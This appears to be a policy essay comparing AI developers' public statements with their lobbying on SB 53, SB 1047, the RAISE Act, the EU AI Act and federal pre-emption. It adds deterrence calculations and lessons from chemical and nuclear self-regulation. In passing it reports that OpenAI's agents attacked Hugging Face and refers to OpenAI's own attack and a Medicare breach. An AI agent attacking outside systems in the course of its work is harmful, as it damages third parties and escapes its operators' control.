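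The other explanation is that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had already borne much of this burden, so it would lose relatively little if the law imposed it on competitors too. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) had already pointed out that compliance costs are largely fixed, so big companies can bear them more easily, and warned that calls for regulation from Google and OpenAI could entrench both.

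The moat theory is a weak explanation if the rivals are start-ups, because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers. Lehane also wants federal safety requirements to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. The rivals with the highest compliance costs are therefore likely to be other large developers, which can afford them. Kimura thinks OpenAI could gain an advantage and that the protections may still be necessary, which seems right. The proposed duties would have covered OpenAI's own attack, and they would be useful even if the company's motives were mixed.

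A better test of sincerity is whether OpenAI was already doing what it wanted the law to require, and it wasn't doing so when it came to notifying victims. On 9 September, when Lehane repeated the call for prompt written notice, OpenAI still hadn't told Australia about the Medicare breach, which it had known about since August.

OpenAI's support for other bills also has limits. On 9 September it endorsed two California bills on independent assessment and AI auditors, after the legislature had passed both. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Newsom signed them. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supports, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. In April, OpenAI testified in favour of a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to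 Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

### Anthropic and SB 53

Anthropic is the only frontier developer listed as a supporter of SB 53 in the Assembly committee's summary. It endorsed the bill in September 2025, just after legislators had narrowed it to a version without outside audits. Amodei told KQED that the bill struck a balance between safety and progress. Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which does require audits.

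Anthropic also stood to gain from SB 53. Ticong's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports the company's argument that the bill would stop rivals from dropping safeguards to gain an edge. Anthropic said it already followed similar practices, so the law would bind its competitors while requiring little change from Anthropic itself. This self-interest should count against Anthropic's motives in 2025 if it counts against OpenAI's in 2026. The difference is that Anthropic backed the bill while it could still fail.

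### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's leaders have spoken in favour of regulation. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called for governments to set "rules of the road", and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has said that AI "can and should be regulated", according to the Future of Life Institute. But Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047 and strict EU duties for general-purpose models, arguing that the EU rules should target particular uses. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, objected to SB 53, and other groups with ties to Google opposed New York's RAISE Act.

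Meta lobbied EU institutions in 2022 and 2023 for lighter rules and exemptions for open-source systems. It also lobbied against SB 1047 and opposed the RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Meta is less open to a charge of hypocrisy than Google, because its leaders have more often played down extreme risks, but its lobbying is still an obstacle to regulation.

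Musk has called for regulatory oversight of AI since 2014, and he posted in support of SB 1047. But the Future of Life Institute has since found no public stance from his company xAI on SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 or federal pre-emption.

Trade associations make lobbying harder to trace. Google and Meta both belong to CCIA, which opposed Illinois's SB 315 and opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Membership doesn't prove that either company agreed with every position, so it is weaker evidence than a signed letter. But members can disagree publicly, and neither company appears to have done so.

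| Company | Measure | Public position | Lobbying record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act | For regulation in general; critical of the Act | Asked officials in 2022 not to class general-purpose systems as high-risk | Law, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
| Google, Meta | EU AI Act | Against strict duties for general-purpose models | Both pressed for lighter duties | As above |
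| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Against | Argued that it would hinder innovation | Vetoed |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Concerns, then cautious support | Helped to shape the final text | Vetoed |
| Google, Meta | SB 1047 | Against | Both opposed the safety rules as a burden on innovation | Vetoed |
| xAI | SB 1047 | Musk in favour | None found | Vetoed |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | None found in 2025; in favour by July 2026 | Asked Newsom to accept the EU code or a federal agreement as compliance | Law, without that exemption |
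| Anthropic | SB 53 | In favour | Endorsed the bill before the final votes | Law |
| Google, Meta | SB 53 | None found in their own names | Trade groups opposed it unless amended | Law, after large concessions |
| Google, Meta | RAISE Act | None found in their own names | Trade groups opposed it | Law, in a version close to California's |
| OpenAI, Meta | Federal pre-emption | In favour | Both argued for it in 2025 | Congress dropped a ban on state AI laws |
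| Anthropic | Federal pre-emption | Against | Amodei defended the states' authority | As above |

### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Companies usually defend it as a way to avoid fifty different sets of rules, which is a fair concern. But it can also leave no rules at all if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to pre-empt state AI laws. Its proposal included no national framework to replace them, according to The Verge Today's *Openai trump proposal regulation*. Meta also wanted pre-emption, while Anthropic opposed it. Google asked for federal leadership on several AI issues. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which examined AI companies' submissions to the federal government, describes pleas for "regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation".

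That summer, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws but removed it from a budget bill before the Senate passed the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic wrote that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this departed from Anthropic's earlier position, but the two are compatible, because a company can prefer one national law and still object to removing state laws before that law exists.

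### Political spending

Companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025. By May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million on candidates from both parties who support a national framework for AI. The Future of Life Institute says the group aims to fight "burdensome regulation", including pre-release safety testing and liability requirements.

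OpenAI, by contrast, now asks Congress for common testing standards. Lehane has said that the company does not directly fund any super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Brockman's involvement doesn't represent OpenAI's official position, but it matters because he is one of the company's most senior figures and the group he backs opposes a policy OpenAI says it wants.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates. Anthropic donated in its own name, so the public can compare the donation directly with the company's statements.

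Federal lobbying has grown quickly too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported working on AI issues, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count covers far more than frontier developers and includes work on data centres and self-driving vehicles. It doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for.

### How to tell a preference from obstruction

A company may sincerely want federal rules but oppose state ones, or share a bill's aim but dislike its text. From the outside, this can look the same as obstruction. The most useful evidence is how the company responds when someone offers it what it asked for.

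Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is consistent with an objection to the bill's specific text. The company named the provisions that worried it, worked on amendments, and moved towards support after legislators changed the bill. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal doesn't fit a simple preference for federal rules, because it would have removed state laws without replacing them with national ones.

OpenAI's position in September 2026 is more convincing. It accepted state laws until Congress acts and listed what a federal law should contain, including independent assessment and incident reporting. But Lehane said only that OpenAI expected to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", and did not commit the company to a particular bill. Supporting a specific bill with real penalties while that bill could still fail would be much stronger evidence than another policy paper.

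The trade associations did less well on SB 53. Even after legislators had dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty by 90%, the committee still listed two groups as opposed and three as opposed unless amended. It cautioned that some might not have had time to update their positions, so the list doesn't prove that no version would have satisfied them. Transformer observed that the industry's complaints had changed along with the bill. New text can warrant new objections, but critics who find one after each concession probably don't want the law.

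### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have compared developers' public statements with their lobbying across a full set of bills. The AI Safety Index concluded that the actions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI fall short of their rhetoric on safety, but it based this on reviewers' judgement rather than a count.

The most systematic related work is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry steers the rules or the regulator to its own benefit. The researchers listed 27 ways this can happen, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and funding research. They then read 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and marked 249 examples by hand, most often attempts to shape public debate and violations or contested readings of existing laws. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles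 innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

These figures describe what appeared in the chosen articles, not how often companies lobby or succeed. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. News outlets also favour conflict, so a company that quietly supported a bill would be less likely to appear.

George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes a study that tested what OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI claim about responsible AI against their documents and chatbots. The study did not cover lobbying. A similar comparison for lobbying would need meeting records and private submissions like those *Time* obtained in Brussels, which cover only one company and one law.

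## When does it pay a company to comply?

For a company that cares only about money, it pays to obey a rule when the expected cost of breaking it exceeds the gain. California's penalties are too small to deter a large developer from breaking a rule that is expensive to follow. The EU's penalties could be large enough to do so even if the chance of a fine were fairly low. Experience in the chemical and nuclear industries suggests that self-regulation works better when outsiders can check on companies and punish them.

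### The deterrence calculation

A company that cares only about money complies when

p × F + R > G

- p is the chance that an authority catches the company and makes it pay.
- F is the penalty.
- R is the reputation and business the company can expect to lose.
- G is what the company gains by breaking the rule, for example by releasing a model sooner or spending less on tests.

A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $76,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. Press reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's yearly revenue slightly above $40 billion, based on recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

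The expected penalty shrinks with the chance of having to pay it:

| Chance of being caught and fined | Expected SB 53 penalty, one violation | Expected EU penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million (13 minutes of revenue) | $1.2 billion (11 days) |
| 50% | $500,000 (7 minutes) | $600 million (5.5 days) |
| 10% | $100,000 (79 seconds) | $120 million (26 hours) |
| 1% | $10,000 (8 seconds) | $12 million (2.6 hours) |

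Suppose a model would raise the company's revenue by 10%, and the company could release it a week early by skipping required tests. The extra week is worth about $77 million, ignoring costs. If the company expects no damage to its reputation, one SB 53 penalty wouldn't deter it, even if a fine were certain. California would have to prove at least 77 violations, each fined at the maximum, to cancel the gain. The EU's maximum fine would deter the company if the chance of paying it were above about 6.4%.

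Both results use the maximum penalty, but regulators often impose less. The EU also bases its maximum on turnover in the previous financial year, which can be far below a fast-growing company's current annualized revenue.

The chance of a fine depends on whether anyone notices the breach and whether an authority then acts and wins. If each breach had a 50% chance of being noticed and a 20% chance of then leading to a fine, the overall chance would be 10%. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the chance of enforcement matters. Critics alleged a breach within days of the release, but nine months later California had not said publicly whether it agreed.

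Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains from the particular breach, not on what the company is worth. If publishing a required document costs $50,000, a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, or $100,000 on average, makes it cheaper to publish. Gallagher argues that a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion, which is right for expensive duties but not for cheap ones like this. SB 53's penalties may therefore be large enough to get companies to publish documents but too small to make them delay a flagship model.

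Lost business can cost a company far more than a fine. A US government order in June 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for about 18 days, although Anthropic had not been found to have broken a rule. If a company with $40 billion of annual revenue lost a product that earned 1% of it, 18 days offline would cost about $20 million, or 20 times SB 53's maximum fine. The case shows why a power to stop sales can be a stronger deterrent than a power to fine.

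### Two companies and one promise

A company's bad conduct can also damage its rivals' reputations. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company then has a reason to let others do the expensive work.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two developers promise to finish certain safety tests before each release, and each expects to earn $100 million from its next model before any of the following effects:

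- Keeping the promise costs a company $20 million.
- Each company that breaks the promise costs both companies $25 million in lost public trust.
- If only one company breaks it, that company releases first and takes $35 million of business from the other.

The table gives each company's profit in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 80, 80 | 20, 110 |
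| A breaks it | 110, 20 | 50, 50 |

Each company earns 80 if both keep the promise and 50 if both break it. But if B keeps the promise, A can raise its profit from 80 to 110 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A earns 50 by breaking it too, instead of 20 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both break the promise. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty solves the problem if its expected cost to the company that breaks the promise is more than $30 million. With a $100 million fine and a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost is only $10 million, so both companies still break the promise. If audits raise the chance to 50%, the expected cost is $50 million and the choice changes:

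| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 80, 80 | 20, 60 |
| A breaks it | 60, 20 | 0, 0 |

Now each company does better by keeping the promise, whatever the other does. Verification and fines can partly replace each other. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $300 million, but if it is 50%, the fine would only have to exceed $60 million.

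A penalty is less reliable if it falls on both companies when either breaks the promise. Suppose any breach leads to stricter rules that cost companies A and B $50 million each. If A expects B to keep the promise, A earns more by keeping it too ($80 million instead of $60 million). But if A expects B to break it, the stricter rules will come anyway, and A loses less by also breaking it. The outcome depends on whether the companies trust each other to keep the promise.

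Verification can help even without a fine if the companies face the same choice with every release. A company that breaks the promise gains $30 million once. If its rival notices and stops keeping the promise too, each earns $30 million less on every later release than if both had kept the promise. Over three or more releases, a company therefore has a financial reason to keep the promise, unless it thinks winning the first one would give it a lasting lead.

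Gallagher argues that Anthropic's old policy failed "not because its requirements were wrong, but because they applied to Anthropic alone". This matches Anthropic's own argument about competition, and would make Anthropic the company that earns 20 while its rival earns 110. But a company will keep its promise whatever its rivals do if it expects a breach to damage it enough. In the example, a company would do so if breaking the promise cost it more than $55 million in lost trust, instead of $25 million. This may be partly why OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face, without waiting for its rivals to pause too.

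### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Most people polled did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

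The programme had more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, much as AI developers choose their own capability thresholds. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had not expelled any company for falling short.

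King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used government data from 1987 to 1996 on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

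Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. It was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it didn't make members improve faster.

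Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same period, so anyone who compared only members' emissions before and after they joined could easily have credited Responsible Care with the drop.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to account for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

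Membership in the programme does appear to have reduced industrial accidents over the same years, although estimates of the effect differ by a factor of more than four. This fits the deterrence condition fairly well, because an accident damages the company's own plant and interrupts its business, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

Members later had to get outside certification, but Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that its introduction in 2005 made no statistically detectable difference to how fast members' emissions fell compared with those of other plants. One possible reason is that the codes set no targets for cutting emissions, so a certifier could approve a company's procedures even if the company polluted heavily. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI developer follows its safety framework even if the framework requires little.

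### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

US nuclear operators built a much stricter system. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, describes how it worked around 2010:

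1. A team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. Some team members came from other power companies, but none could come from the company under inspection.
2. INPO gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. A grade of 5 triggered a shutdown.
3. At a yearly private meeting, INPO showed all 26 chief executives every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
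4. The industry's mutual insurer looked at the grades and charged better sites lower premiums. A company that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical US nuclear reactor went from producing about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s to about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

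This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the chemical studies because there was no group of similar plants outside INPO to compare with. The figures come from testimony by INPO's own chief executive. Better technology and federal regulation probably contributed too, and operators had a financial reason to keep reactors running. INPO may well have helped, but the figures don't show how much.

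People also disagree about why INPO worked. Claims Journal (2010) credited top executives' involvement and tough private reviews by peers, not federal authority or costly penalties. King and Lenox thought the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was important because it could punish companies that ignored INPO.

The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports King and Lenox, because peer pressure mattered there but a regulator backed it. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but the plant shut only when the NRC ordered it to. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to reopen it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

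INPO's secrecy may have kept some safety problems from the public. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the NRC did not replace its own inspections with INPO's. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

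### Where the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few leading developers, and they share an interest in preventing an accident that could turn the public against all of them. They also employ many of the people who understand the technology best.

But nuclear operators faced less competition, partly because of how the government regulated them, and they ran known designs at fixed sites. AI developers compete fiercely, change their products constantly, and have valuable secrets that an inspector from a rival could pass on to their employer. The oil spill commission raised similar concerns about copying INPO in the oil industry, and also noted that companies might fear breaking antitrust law.

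The nuclear and AI industries differ most in who can punish a company. In the United States, a nuclear plant needs a federal licence and insurance, while an AI developer needs no licence to release a model, and no insurer plays the role that the nuclear industry's does. The Frontier Model Forum can't shut down a model. The European Commission's power to keep a model off the market is probably the closest equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power over a plant.

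An AI version of INPO would also have to stay separate from the groups that lobby for developers. The oil spill commission thought the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, was unfit to police its members because it had long opposed safety rules. Peer inspection would still need government authority to back it. The commission cites a voluntary US programme that from 2004 let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

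### Who should write the rules?

There are serious arguments for letting companies write their own rules besides Dean Ball's point that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to keep up. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and aim for more than minimizing legal risk. Governments also struggle to hire enough experts. The oil spill commission concluded that regulators were unlikely ever to match the oil industry's technical knowledge, partly because they couldn't match its salaries.

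Britain's offshore oil regulation uses a compromise called a safety case, in which a company identifies the dangers of its own operation and explains how it will control them. The Deepwater Horizon spill commission favoured this approach. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* objected that it is essentially self-regulation and leaves difficult work to oil companies that regulators should do themselves.

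Government's shortage of experts is a good reason to involve people from industry, but not to let each company write its own rules. In financial accounting, which Gallagher takes as her model, writing the standards, applying them and checking the accounts are separate jobs.

INPO divided the work in a similar way, even though the industry ran it. It set common objectives that went beyond the legal minimum and let each operator decide how to meet them. It charged each company fees based on how many reactors the company owned, so it could pay salaries comparable to the industry's and hire experts without relying on a government budget. An AI standards body could work the same way. For example, it could require every developer to show that a skilled criminal group couldn't steal its model weights, but let each one choose its defences.

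According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws partly on King's research, successful programmes tend to rely on outside pressure or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, often through third parties, and have a way to revise their rules. A company can easily revise a framework it wrote itself, but writing one does not provide outside pressure or impartial checks.

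The accounting comparison has a weakness, though, because accountants broadly agree on how to count money, whereas AI researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. If a standards body had adopted xAI's 50% limit on the MASK test, every developer might now be working towards a poor measure of risk. It would be safer to start with duties that don't depend on unsettled science, such as deadlines for telling victims about a breach, records of who approved a release, and access for auditors. Standards for dangerous capabilities could follow as the tests improve, each with a fixed review date.
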